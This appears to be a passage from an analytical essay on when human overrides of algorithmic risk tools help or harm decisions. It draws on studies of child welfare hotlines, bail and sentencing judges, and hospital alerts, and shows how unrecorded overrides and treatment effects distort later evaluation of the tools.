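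The researchers visited the office in July 2021 to find out how staff had done this. They watched nine caseworkers and four supervisors at work and interviewed them. Most said they weighed the whole report rather than trying to change the racial balance. One supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

In one case, the tool gave the maximum score of 20 to a family with several earlier reports and heavy use of public mental health services. The child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in an investigation. In another, the tool gave a mother of four a middling score of 11. The caseworker wanted to investigate because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, a recent truancy case and serious dental problems, but would have screened it out if only one or two of these had been present.

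Many staff thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's contact with public agencies. A family that paid for private therapy left fewer records than one that relied on public services, and Black families on average had more contact with those services. Five caseworkers also allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. One described a white 15-year-old boy who needed nine root canals and hadn't been to the dentist in five years. The caseworker believed the boy's race was why the dentist hadn't reported the family. Staff also discussed doubtful cases with one another, often over the cubicle walls.

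These explanations are plausible, but staff gave them more than three years after the decisions, when they were using a later version of the tool. The researchers had also shown staff the figures on racial disparities before asking for their thoughts.

Even random overrides would have narrowed the gap, so a narrower gap is not by itself evidence of good judgement. Staff departed from the tool's hypothetical decision for about 36% of children, close to the one-third that WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* reported in 2022. If they had chosen that 36% at random, the tool's rates of 71% and 51% would have become about 56% and 50%, a gap of less than six points, because reversing decisions at random moves both groups' rates towards 50%.

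The totals in Cheng's study also don't show that staff overrode the tool more readily in favour of Black families. Of the children the tool would have screened in, staff screened out about 31% of the Black children and 35% of the white children. Of those it would have screened out, staff screened in about 45% of the Black children and 40% of the white children. These differences aren't evidence of prejudice, since Black children may have had higher scores within each group. But the rates suggest that the gap narrowed mainly because the tool would have screened in so many more Black children, which gave staff more of those recommendations to reject. They also fit Fogliato and colleagues' finding that staff followed the tool to a similar extent for both groups.

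Whether the rejections were correct depends on what the decision is for. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool predicted its target outcomes, such as placement outside the home, better than staff did. But staff also considered whether a child was in danger now and whether a visit would help. The child in custody may well have had a high risk of a bad outcome over the next two years. The caseworker could accept that prediction and still be right that an investigation would achieve nothing.

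Comparing staff with the tool alone also gives little evidence of whether the tool helped or harmed Black families. The county's 2024 review cites research by Rittenhouse and colleagues, who found that the racial gap among the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6 points before the tool to 1.8 points after. Fogliato and colleagues found no significant change overall. The studies differ in period and method, and Rittenhouse and colleagues studied later versions of the tool. Staff and the tool together may have produced a smaller gap than either would have alone.

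### What made the corrections possible

Even without the fault, the tool would have lacked information that staff in Allegheny County had. The first version did not use the current allegation, so if a caller described a toddler alone in a flat, the score still depended entirely on the family's records. Staff heard the allegation and could also read those records themselves. When the tool wrongly counted a parent's history as zero, they could still find the correct history on another screen.

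An override is less likely to correct an error if the worker and the system rely on the same faulty data. If the county's records had been wrong, staff reading them would have made the same mistake as the tool. Adding the allegation to the second version increased staff confidence in the tool and probably improved its predictions, but it also left staff with less independent information for checking the score.

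They also had time to look up a parent's history and ask a colleague for a second opinion. A typical referral took 30 to 60 minutes to process, while interviews by Poland's employment counsellors averaged about five minutes.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also point to the call workers' experience. The county had no risk assessment tool before August 2016, and many of the workers had learned to judge a referral from the raw records. They could still do this when the score was wrong. It is unknown whether people hired after the tool arrived would have done as well.

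In late 2017, staff departures, medical leave and a rise in calls left the hotline short-staffed, and the remaining workers no longer had time to follow the full procedure. They sorted new reports into serious, possibly serious and probably not serious based only on the initial report, before reviewing the family's records or running the tool. Some families in the last group waited a week or two before anyone ran the tool, and then scored as high risk.

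A high score does not prove that those children came to harm, and the scores may have been faulty. But staff who had often compensated for the tool's missing records were now making decisions without reading the records either. Their managers did not report the change, and the department had no monitoring that would have revealed it. The department later wrote that it had been "lucky to catch the issue at all".

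## When overrides add nothing or make decisions worse

In Allegheny County, staff formed a view of each family before they saw its risk score, which protected some children when the score was faulty. Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, also formed their views first, but their tool had no known fault. They almost never changed their minds after seeing the score, so they didn't benefit from any useful information it could have added.

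*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of meetings in which teams of caseworkers decided whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In a randomised trial, the county gave only some teams access to the risk score. It filmed 52 meetings but properly saved only 41 recordings, which cover 207 referrals.

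The tool, the Douglas County Decision Aide, used 460 pieces of information from child welfare and public benefits records to predict whether a child would be placed outside the home within two years. Its scores ran from 1 to 20. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of placement, and those who scored 20 had a 35% chance. Caseworkers could read the current report and the parents' criminal records, which the tool did not use.

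A team spent about 12 minutes on a typical referral, going through the family's history, reading the new report and discussing what to do. The county told teams with access to the score to open it only after this first discussion, and then to consider it in their final decision.

### Explaining the score away

When the score agreed with the team's decision, the caseworkers noted this and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question it. Scores in the middle of the range frustrated people who had to choose between two options. "That's a very neutral number for me," one caseworker said of a score of 12. The screen also displayed the share of children placed outside the home at each score, which a team could have used to choose a cut-off, but nobody discussed these figures.

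Caseworkers paid most attention to scores that contradicted their own judgment, and mostly looked for faults in the tool. Some of their objections were sound. One caseworker pointed out that the tool didn't account for a child's injury from a fight with their mother. Other objections were based on misunderstandings, such as the belief that a parent's criminal record would raise the score. Sometimes the team guessed the score before looking. One caseworker guessed 8, learned that the score was 15, asked about the family's history and decided to "stick with 8".

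One team screened out a neglect report despite a score of 19. A caseworker argued that the child did get soap, even if only small pieces, and had eventually made it home from school. This may have been the right decision, since even among children with the highest score, about two-thirds were not placed outside the home within two years. The transcripts don't cover what happened to the children afterwards.

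The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision, and both times the team became more cautious. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker urged colleagues to reconsider a report of physical abuse because nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. The other case was a report of sexual abuse with a score of 20. The team had screened it out because the child already had an open referral, but a caseworker then felt uncomfortable and messaged the colleagues handling that referral.

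Eiermann and colleagues also used a logistic regression to test whether teams investigated high-scoring children more often, and found no significant association. Each extra point went with about 2% lower odds of an investigation (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04, *p* = 0.72). But the estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with a wide range of effects. Compared with a child who scored 1, a child who scored 20 could have anything from 85% lower odds of an investigation to three times the odds.

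This test also does not measure the effect of displaying the score. Caseworkers who never saw the score could still have made decisions that correlated with it, because they read much of the history that the score is based on. The transcripts are better evidence that the score had little effect.

Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool. The caseworkers followed the procedure, opened the score when they were supposed to and did not seem to see it as a threat to their authority. But the tool was still new to them, and they may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

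A team that sticks to its first decision gets the same result as it would have without the tool. That is worse than following the tool if the score is more accurate than the team's judgment, and finding out requires tracking what happens to the children.

### Trials that measured what happened next

The wider Douglas County trial, which Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published in 2025, also found modest effects. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams that could see the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. The two decisions that changed in the transcripts fit this pattern. Caseworkers may have feared missing a child in danger more than making an unnecessary visit.

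Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a similar tool in a large county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The data covered about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, one for each child named in each referral. They report that access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk referrals and moved some other cases to a less intrusive kind of assessment, but did not affect higher-risk referrals. The effects faded over time, even though more teams were opening the score.

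This evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. Haim and Vaithianathan's abstract describes a comparison of how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool was introduced, but they acknowledge that unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning and afternoon meetings apart in the earlier period. Afterward, morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, the opposite of what a reduction in investigations would suggest. The reported effect therefore depends heavily on the choice of sample and statistical adjustments.

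Haim and Vaithianathan also found that the score predicted removals from home within two years better than the teams' decisions did. They argue that teams should generally rely on the score unless the new report gives them reason not to. Vaithianathan works at the research centre that helped develop the Douglas County tool and so has a stake in this argument, though it could still be right.

The more serious problem is that decisions are judged by whether the child is later removed from home, although a decision to investigate is not a prediction of removal. If a visit leads to help that keeps the family together, the decision to investigate looks like a false alarm. In Douglas County, caseworkers justified four decisions to screen out a report by noting that the family was already seeing a social worker or that the parents had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor. If one of those children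 later went into foster care, the decision would count as a miss, even though a second investigation might have added nothing.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, that gave some child protection workers access to an algorithm while they decided which reports to investigate. The trial used a measure of harm that the workers do not control. Access reduced hospital visits related to maltreatment, and child injuries fell by 29%. At any given level of predicted risk, workers with access focused more on the children at greater risk of harm, apparently because the algorithm led them to examine other information more carefully. The paper also estimated that workers and the algorithm together did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

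That result makes the evidence from Douglas County harder to interpret. A score can improve decisions without bringing them closer to the score, so a weak association between scores and decisions does not prove that a tool is useless.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports another randomised trial, covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who received a score arranged more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Workers in other agencies clearly do use scores, so the Douglas County caseworkers' habit of explaining them away may be partly due to local conditions. The Douglas County caseworkers saw the score last, had little idea how it worked and received no advice on how to respond to a given score.

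### Bail judges who did worse than the algorithm

The strongest evidence that overrides can make decisions worse comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). It covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm recommended detaining about 16% of defendants and releasing the rest. The final result differed from the recommendation in 18% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release.

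Angelova and colleagues judged decisions by pretrial misconduct, meaning that a released defendant missed a court date or was arrested again. A stricter judge will have less of it, because people in jail can't miss court, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 83 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who disagreed with the algorithm only about how many people to release would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.

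The comparison is difficult because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the researchers could use outcomes under judges who released nearly everyone with a similar score and extrapolate to a judge who released them all. The results depend on this step, because without the information from random assignment, the data would be compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

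Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, overriding raised the misconduct rate among people released by 2.4 percentage points.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the data. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and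 money.

It would be hard to let only the better judges override, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify reliably which ones were better, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge.

These judges also had little chance to learn anything useful. They generally decided from a short written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes, usually without any questions to the defendant. The report listed some facts that the algorithm ignored, such as homelessness, but Allegheny's call workers had far more information when they spent 30 to 60 minutes on a referral. The study is good evidence against quick overrides based on a few extra lines of text, but weaker evidence against overrides by a nurse who can examine the patient.

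The objection that judges might also have had other aims is weaker here than in child protection, because the law told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers also found similar results when they analyzed missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests separately, and when they analyzed defendants of different races, ages and education levels. Releasing a defendant so that he could keep his job may have been humane, but by the legal standard it was an error if he was a worse risk than someone the judge detained.

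Money bail remains a problem because the study counted people who could not pay it as detained. Some apparent overrides were therefore cases in which a judge misjudged what the defendant could afford. The judge still made a mistake, but not necessarily about the defendant's risk.

Results from another court are less favourable to the algorithm. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the first randomised trial of risk assessments with real judges, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American tool, followed them 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. In a separate analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would have made more errors than the judges and imposed cash bail too harshly. Requiring judges in that court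 to follow every recommendation would probably have made decisions worse.

### Overrides that protect the judge

Some judges may depart from a risk score to protect themselves, without knowing anything about the defendant that the score leaves out. Newspapers may name the judge if a released defendant commits a violent crime, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have behaved well.

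Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tested whether such incentives matter. Kentucky judges already had each defendant's predicted risk before June 2011, when a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. If judges had been requiring money bail in these cases because of something they knew about the defendants, a recommendation that contained no new prediction should not have changed their decisions.

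Under the policy, decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk cases compared with high-risk ones. The policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already considered it in about 80% of cases, and adjusted for the rest. For defendants just below the high-risk threshold, the recommendation alone still raised lenient decisions by 30–40%.

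Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges by shifting part of the blame for a bad outcome to whoever had designed it. This fits what Judge Hall told Esthappan, that he sometimes used scores to justify unpopular decisions. But judges could also have followed the recommendation because they read it as a statement of what the legislature wanted. The data show that the recommendation changed decisions but cannot show each judge's reasons.

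Cover has a cost when the recommendation is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who suffers an extra penalty for a mistake made against the algorithm's advice. Let *c* be the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved well, *r* the cost of releasing someone who goes on to offend, and *b* the extra blame if the algorithm had recommended detention. The judge detains anyone whose estimated risk is above this threshold:

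*c* / (*c* + *r* + *b*)

Suppose that *c* is 1 and *r* is 4. Without extra blame, the judge detains people with a risk above 20%. If *b* is 5, the threshold falls to 10%. Now suppose the algorithm recommends detaining a defendant. After considering the recommendation and the facts the algorithm lacks, the judge puts the defendant's risk at 15%. Release would be better for the public, but the judge orders detention because of the possible blame.

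A penalty for overriding prevents corrective overrides along with mistaken ones. The overrides that remain are those the judge feels most confident about, and these are the best ones only if confident judges tend to be right. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that an algorithm should sometimes give no recommendation when it is uncertain, so that the judge can use private information without risking extra blame.

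### Who gets the exceptions

An override that looks like an error may serve an aim that isn't part of the standard used to judge it. That aim may be good or bad.

Overrides are harder to evaluate in sentencing than in bail because judges may legitimately consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk assessment that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), whose research Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, examined which offenders received sentences that departed from its advice. Age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient departures, while race predicted departures towards longer sentences for Black defendants.

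A judge might give someone with a job a lighter sentence because he would lose the job in prison and his family might lose their home. Many people would call that good sentencing, even if the risk score does not support it. Giving a defendant a longer sentence because he is Black serves no legitimate aim. Stevenson and Doleac's comparison makes it hard to defend every departure as mercy or local knowledge, although it does not prove prejudice in any single case, since race may be correlated with facts missing from the data.

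Stevenson and Doleac also estimated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice to divert people from prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but slightly more people would have reoffended. Whether the judges' departures made things worse therefore depends on how many additional prison terms one considers justified to prevent a single crime. The estimate is rough because it assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

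Discretion can also produce unequal results even when no individual judge treats Black and white defendants differently. In an earlier version of the Kentucky study, Albright (2024) found that the lenient recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants with the same risk score, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) used profit to judge merchants' power to override a data-driven tool at a car parts retailer. They concluded that organisations should reconsider the value of letting managers override such tools, a power usually defended on the grounds that merchants know things the tool doesn't.

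Profit can also mislead when it is measured too narrowly. A merchant might stock a slow-selling part because a local garage needs it twice a year and buys everything else from the same shop. The override loses money on that part, but the owner can judge it by the profit of the whole shop. There is no agreed way to combine prison terms and crimes into a similar total.

Angelova and colleagues cite a similar result from Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that managers who often overrode a hiring tool's recommendations ended up with worse hires. They also cite an exception in medicine, where Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more.

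### Better systems leave less to correct

Most of these studies concern simple statistical tools. As systems become more accurate, workers must be better at telling wrong outputs from right ones for their overrides to reduce errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, workers caught 60% of wrong outputs and overrode 2% of right ones. The table extends that example to more accurate systems, and its last column gives the break-even point, at which workers add as many errors as they remove.

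| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors without overrides | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors with overrides | Tolerable rate of mistaken overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 | 3.2% |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 20 | 28 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 | 0.6% |

With the least accurate system, the workers remove 11 errors on balance. With the most accurate one, they add 14, which more than doubles the number the system would have made alone. A manager might not notice the harm, because total errors still fall from 39 to 24 as the system improves.

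Workers would probably also override at different rates if the system were more accurate. They might learn to trust it and override fewer correct outputs, but to break even with the most accurate system, they would need to override correct outputs at about a fifth of the break-even rate for the least accurate one. They might also catch a smaller share of a better system's mistakes, because rare errors give them little practice, as Bainbridge warned about factory operators.

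The seriousness of the errors matters too. If missing a wrong output does ten times as much harm as overriding a right one, workers who correct six errors and add 20 still prevent three times as much harm as they cause. This could be true of nurses who check drug doses, because a mistaken override may lead only to a short delay and a call to the pharmacist.

In medicine, some systems now do better than the people who might override them, at least in simulated cases. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published that month in *Science*, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more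 typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

Microsoft compared the system with physicians, but did not measure what happens when physicians override it. The comparison suggests that they would need to be selective. A diagnosis has many possible answers, so a physician who rightly rejects the system's answer may still choose another wrong one. Suppose that physicians rejected 60% of the system's wrong answers on the hard cases and then found the right diagnosis 36% of the time, their overall success rate. In 100 cases, they would reject about ten of the system's 17 wrong answers and correct fewer than four. Rejecting four of its 83 right answers would cancel the gain.

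The true figure could be better or worse. Physicians may do badly on the same cases the system gets wrong, or they may get some of them right because they make different kinds of mistakes.

A simulation also leaves out much of what makes overrides useful. The physician works from a written case, so can't use unrecorded facts, such as how the patient walks or that the chart belongs to someone else. A test of diagnosis doesn't show whether a patient will accept the treatment or whether the ward has enough staff to provide it safely.

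These gaps matter more for some patients than for others, which an average error rate hides. A sepsis alert might be wrong for 1% of patients overall but for 30% of those on dialysis, if its data don't include their treatment. Nurses who caught 60% of the errors in that group could override up to about 26% of the correct alerts before they introduced more errors than they corrected. For everyone else, the same catch rate would put the limit below 0.6%.

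## How missing overrides mislead evaluators

If a hospital knew how often its sepsis alert was wrong for dialysis patients, it could warn its nurses. Measuring this requires separating the alert's mistakes from the nurses' responses to them. If the nurses' overrides aren't recorded, the data contain only the combined result of the alert and the nurses' decisions. An evaluator may then credit the alert with the nurses' corrections or blame it for the nurses' mistakes.

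### Ten thousand cases and an editable form

Suppose an agency uses a tool to decide who qualifies for a benefit. In a year the tool handles 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong, so it is 95% accurate. Caseworkers notice 300 of the wrong outputs. The official override form is slow, so they change the applicant's answers until the tool gives the right result. The database keeps only the final version of each case.

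An auditor later checks all 10,000 cases against the correct answers. She finds 200 errors and no overrides, so the tool appears to be 98% accurate and the caseworkers appear to have accepted everything it produced. She could reasonably advise the agency to save money by letting the tool decide alone. The agency would then get 500 errors a year instead of the 200 or so she expected.

Now suppose the caseworkers also make mistakes. In another 190 cases, the tool was right, but they distrusted it and edited the answers until its decision was wrong. The auditor finds 390 errors and attributes them all to the tool, which now looks 96.1% accurate. If the agency removed the caseworkers, errors would rise by 110 rather than 300, because the caseworkers' own mistakes would disappear.

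The list of errors has also become a poor guide to repairs. It omits the 300 errors that would have been most useful to a developer. In 190 of the 390 cases, the tool's original output was right and someone then gave it false information. A developer who changes the formula to "fix" those cases may make it less accurate for applicants for whom the same answers are true.

### The same result from very different tools

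An auditor who suspected that caseworkers were editing forms could not work out the tool's error rate from the 390 errors alone. The earlier error formula contains three unknown rates, one for the tool's errors and two for the workers' overrides, and she knows only the result. All the tools in this table end the year with 390 errors in 10,000 cases.

| Tool's own errors | Corrected by workers | Added by workers | Final errors | Change in errors if the workers left |
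|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 0 | 290 | 390 | −290 |
| 390 (3.9%) | 0 | 0 | 390 | 0 |
| 500 (5%) | 300 | 190 | 390 | +110 |
| 1,500 (15%) | 1,195 | 85 | 390 | +1,110 |

Removing the workers would cut errors by about three-quarters with the most accurate of these tools and almost quadruple them with the least accurate. The auditor cannot tell from the final error rate which row is correct. Any tool could produce that rate, from one that is never wrong, whose workers made 390 correct outputs wrong, to one that is always wrong, whose workers corrected 9,610.

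Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that more data of the same kind would not solve it. With a million cases, the auditor would know the 3.9% more precisely but still could not tell which row is correct. She can use common sense to rule out the extremes, since staff would not have time to edit 9,610 forms in secret. But a tool that is wrong 15% of the time is plausible, as Allegheny County's faulty risk scores showed.

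### What a stored output adds

If the software kept its first output for every case alongside the final decision, the auditor could infer the overrides even without recorded reasons. She would find 490 cases in which the two differed. Checking these against the correct answers would show that the final decision was right in 300 and wrong in 190. Since only two decisions are possible, the tool must have been wrong in the 300 and right in the 190. In the other 9,510 cases the tool and the caseworker agreed, and both were wrong in 200. Adding the 300 to the 200 gives the tool's true total of 500 errors. She could also calculate that workers corrected 60% of the tool's wrong outputs and wrongly overrode 2% of its right ones.

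The stored outputs would help her even if she could not check each case. Suppose an outside inspection found that 390 final decisions were wrong, but did not identify them. If all 390 were mistaken overrides, the other 100 overrides were corrective and the tool made only 100 errors. If none were, all 490 overrides were corrective and the tool made 880 errors (490 corrected and 390 missed). The tool's error rate must therefore lie between 1% and 8.8%, which is a wide range, but without the stored outputs it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

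She still would not know why the workers disagreed. The 300 corrections might all come from one misread income field or from hundreds of unrelated problems, and the two cases would need different fixes.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) makes the same separation in general form. It expresses the result of an assisted decision as the result of always following the advice, plus the gain or loss from people's departures from it. For the benefits agency, that means 500 errors minus 110. In the paper's online experiment, people made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms. The most useful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow advice selectively, mainly when unsure. People using it did better than people without advice and better than any algorithm alone. To build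 such advice, a designer needs to know where people go wrong on their own, which is hard to learn from edited records.

### Cases with no outcome to check

So far, the auditor has been able to look up the right answer. Many evaluators can look it up only for people whom the organisation treated in a particular way, a problem researchers call selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of detained defendants, since nobody can observe how they would have behaved if released. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the example of families that a child welfare agency never investigated.

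D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering the problem as a graduate student while advising a company on whether machine learning could improve its small loans. Loan officers made the decisions, and the company had repayment data only for the loans they approved. The following invented numbers illustrate the pattern D'Amour describes.

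| Tool's advice | Officer's decision | Applications | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 600 | 30 |
| Deny | Approve | 100 | 20 |
| Approve | Deny | 80 | Unknown |
| Deny | Deny | 220 | Unknown |

When officers approved loans against the tool's advice, 80 of the 100 borrowers repaid, so the tool made 60 more errors than the officers in that group. Officers also turned down 80 applicants against its advice, and nobody knows how many of them would have repaid. The tool made 80 more errors than the officers there if all of them would have defaulted, and 80 fewer if all would have repaid. Overall, the tool made between 20 fewer errors than the officers and 140 more. The 220 applications that both rejected do not affect the comparison, because the officers and the tool were either both right or both wrong about each one.

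An evaluator might try to narrow this range by looking at similar applicants who received loans. But the officers may have refused the 80 for reasons that are not in the file, such as a vague answer about what the money was for. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that selective labels are harder to handle when the decision maker has seen more than the record contains. In that case, the paper can give only a range for some comparisons.

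If the overrides were unrecorded, the evaluator could not establish even a range. Suppose the officers had altered income figures until the tool agreed with them. The database would show 700 approved loans, 50 of which defaulted, and 300 refusals, with no disagreements. The tool would seem to have a single default rate of 7.1%. The evaluator would not know that 80 of the missing outcomes mattered, and would probably conclude that the officers and the tool were equally good.

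Random assignment can supply some of the information missing from the records. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed the bail trial already mentioned, which randomly determined whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw the tool's recommendation. In a hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 defendants, judges without the recommendation release 700 people, of whom 100 offend, and judges with it release 720, of whom 98 offend. So 600 released people behave well in the first group and 622 in the second. Because the groups are formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. The judges with the recommendation must therefore have detained about 22 fewer of these people. They also wrongly released two fewer people, so they made about 24 fewer errors, although the total number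 of errors in either group remains unknown.

Comparing judges with the tool on its own is harder, because no defendant's bail depended on the tool alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range, as with the loans. Its width depends on cases such as the 70, out of 948, in which a judge imposed cash bail despite seeing a recommendation against it.

### Good warnings that look false

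Acting on a warning can also hide the evidence that it was right. Suppose an alert flags 100 hospital patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 45 of those cases. An evaluator sees 15 flagged patients deteriorate and concludes that 15% of the alerts were right, when 60% were. If another 20 patients deteriorate without an alert, the tool seems to have flagged 15 of 35 cases (43%), when it actually flagged 60 of 80 (75%). A manager relying on these figures might switch off an alert that had helped staff prevent 45 cases.

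Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a published model that makes predictions from hospital records. They altered the data as if clinicians had treated more of the flagged patients and prevented more of the bad outcomes. The model's measured performance fell steeply, although its predictions had not changed. In another simulation, raising the probability of treatment by only 16 percentage points made the share of cases caught look about 40% lower than it was, and the share of alerts that were correct about 65% lower.

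Their proposed correction estimates how many events the additional treatment prevented and adds them back. In the invented example, an evaluator who knew about the 45 prevented cases would add them to the 15 observed ones and recover the true 60. The method requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works and an accurate count of who received it. An unrecorded override would make the count wrong. If a nurse accepts the sepsis order on the screen but withholds the fluids without recording it, the evaluator will assume that the fluids protected a patient who never received them.

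Overridden alerts are a biased test of accuracy, even though those patients go untreated, because nurses tend to dismiss alerts for patients who look well. If one in ten patients deteriorates after a nurse dismisses the alert, the alert may still be right far more than 10% of the time for patients whose alerts nurses follow.

Hospitals can look for substitute evidence instead. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a monitoring method that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with a model's predictions, and cautions that the extracted diagnoses may be wrong. They may also not be independent of the predictions. A radiologist who saw a prediction before writing the report could have repeated its mistake, and the diagnosis and prediction would then agree even though both were wrong.

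### Bad advice that looks accurate

Treatment decisions can make a harmful tool look good, too. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, so it reserves the treatment for those likely to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and correctly predicts that people with fast-growing tumours are less likely to survive. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the people it would help most.

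In a hypothetical example, everyone receives radiotherapy before the change. Of 100 people with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive for six months, and of 100 with fast-growing ones, 40 do. If the model predicts survival for the first group and death for the second, it is right 120 times out of 200. Under the new policy, 60 of the first group still survive but only 20 of the second. The 20 additional deaths make the model right 140 times, so an evaluator would see its accuracy rise from 60% to 70%.

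If doctors quietly gave radiotherapy to half of the 20 people with fast-growing tumours, ten would survive, and the model's accuracy would fall to 65%. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would think the model was getting worse and might tell the doctors to follow it more closely.

A tool's accuracy can rise or fall whether the tool is helpful or harmful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their simplified setting, an evaluator can tell whether the tool helped or harmed if she also knows whether the predicted event is desirable and whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one. Few hospitals are that simple, and unrecorded overrides would leave her unsure what doctors did before and after the tool was introduced.

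They also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has been useless for decisions, because nobody's outcome has changed. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk go on to have the event. A tool's calibration would be stable in this way if staff ignored it. Caseworkers who routinely explain away a risk score, as those in Douglas County did, may therefore help it pass its annual check.

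### Retraining on records that workers altered

Developers often retrain a tool on recent records to keep it up to date. If staff acted on the tool's warnings, it has already influenced the patient outcomes in those records. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated the effects using data from 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston. After a single retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (its ability to recognise patients who would survive), according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

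Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of blood results used to die. The model's alerts lead doctors to treat these patients early, and the number falls to ten. A retrained model will assign the pattern a 10% risk and rank these patients below others who are actually in less danger. To catch as many deaths as before, the hospital would have to lower the alarm threshold, which would trigger more alarms for patients who survive.

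One model can also spoil the data for another. In the same study, a new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital was already using a model for kidney injury. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that preventing one complication also prevents deaths it would have caused, so the records no longer reflect the old link between symptoms and death.

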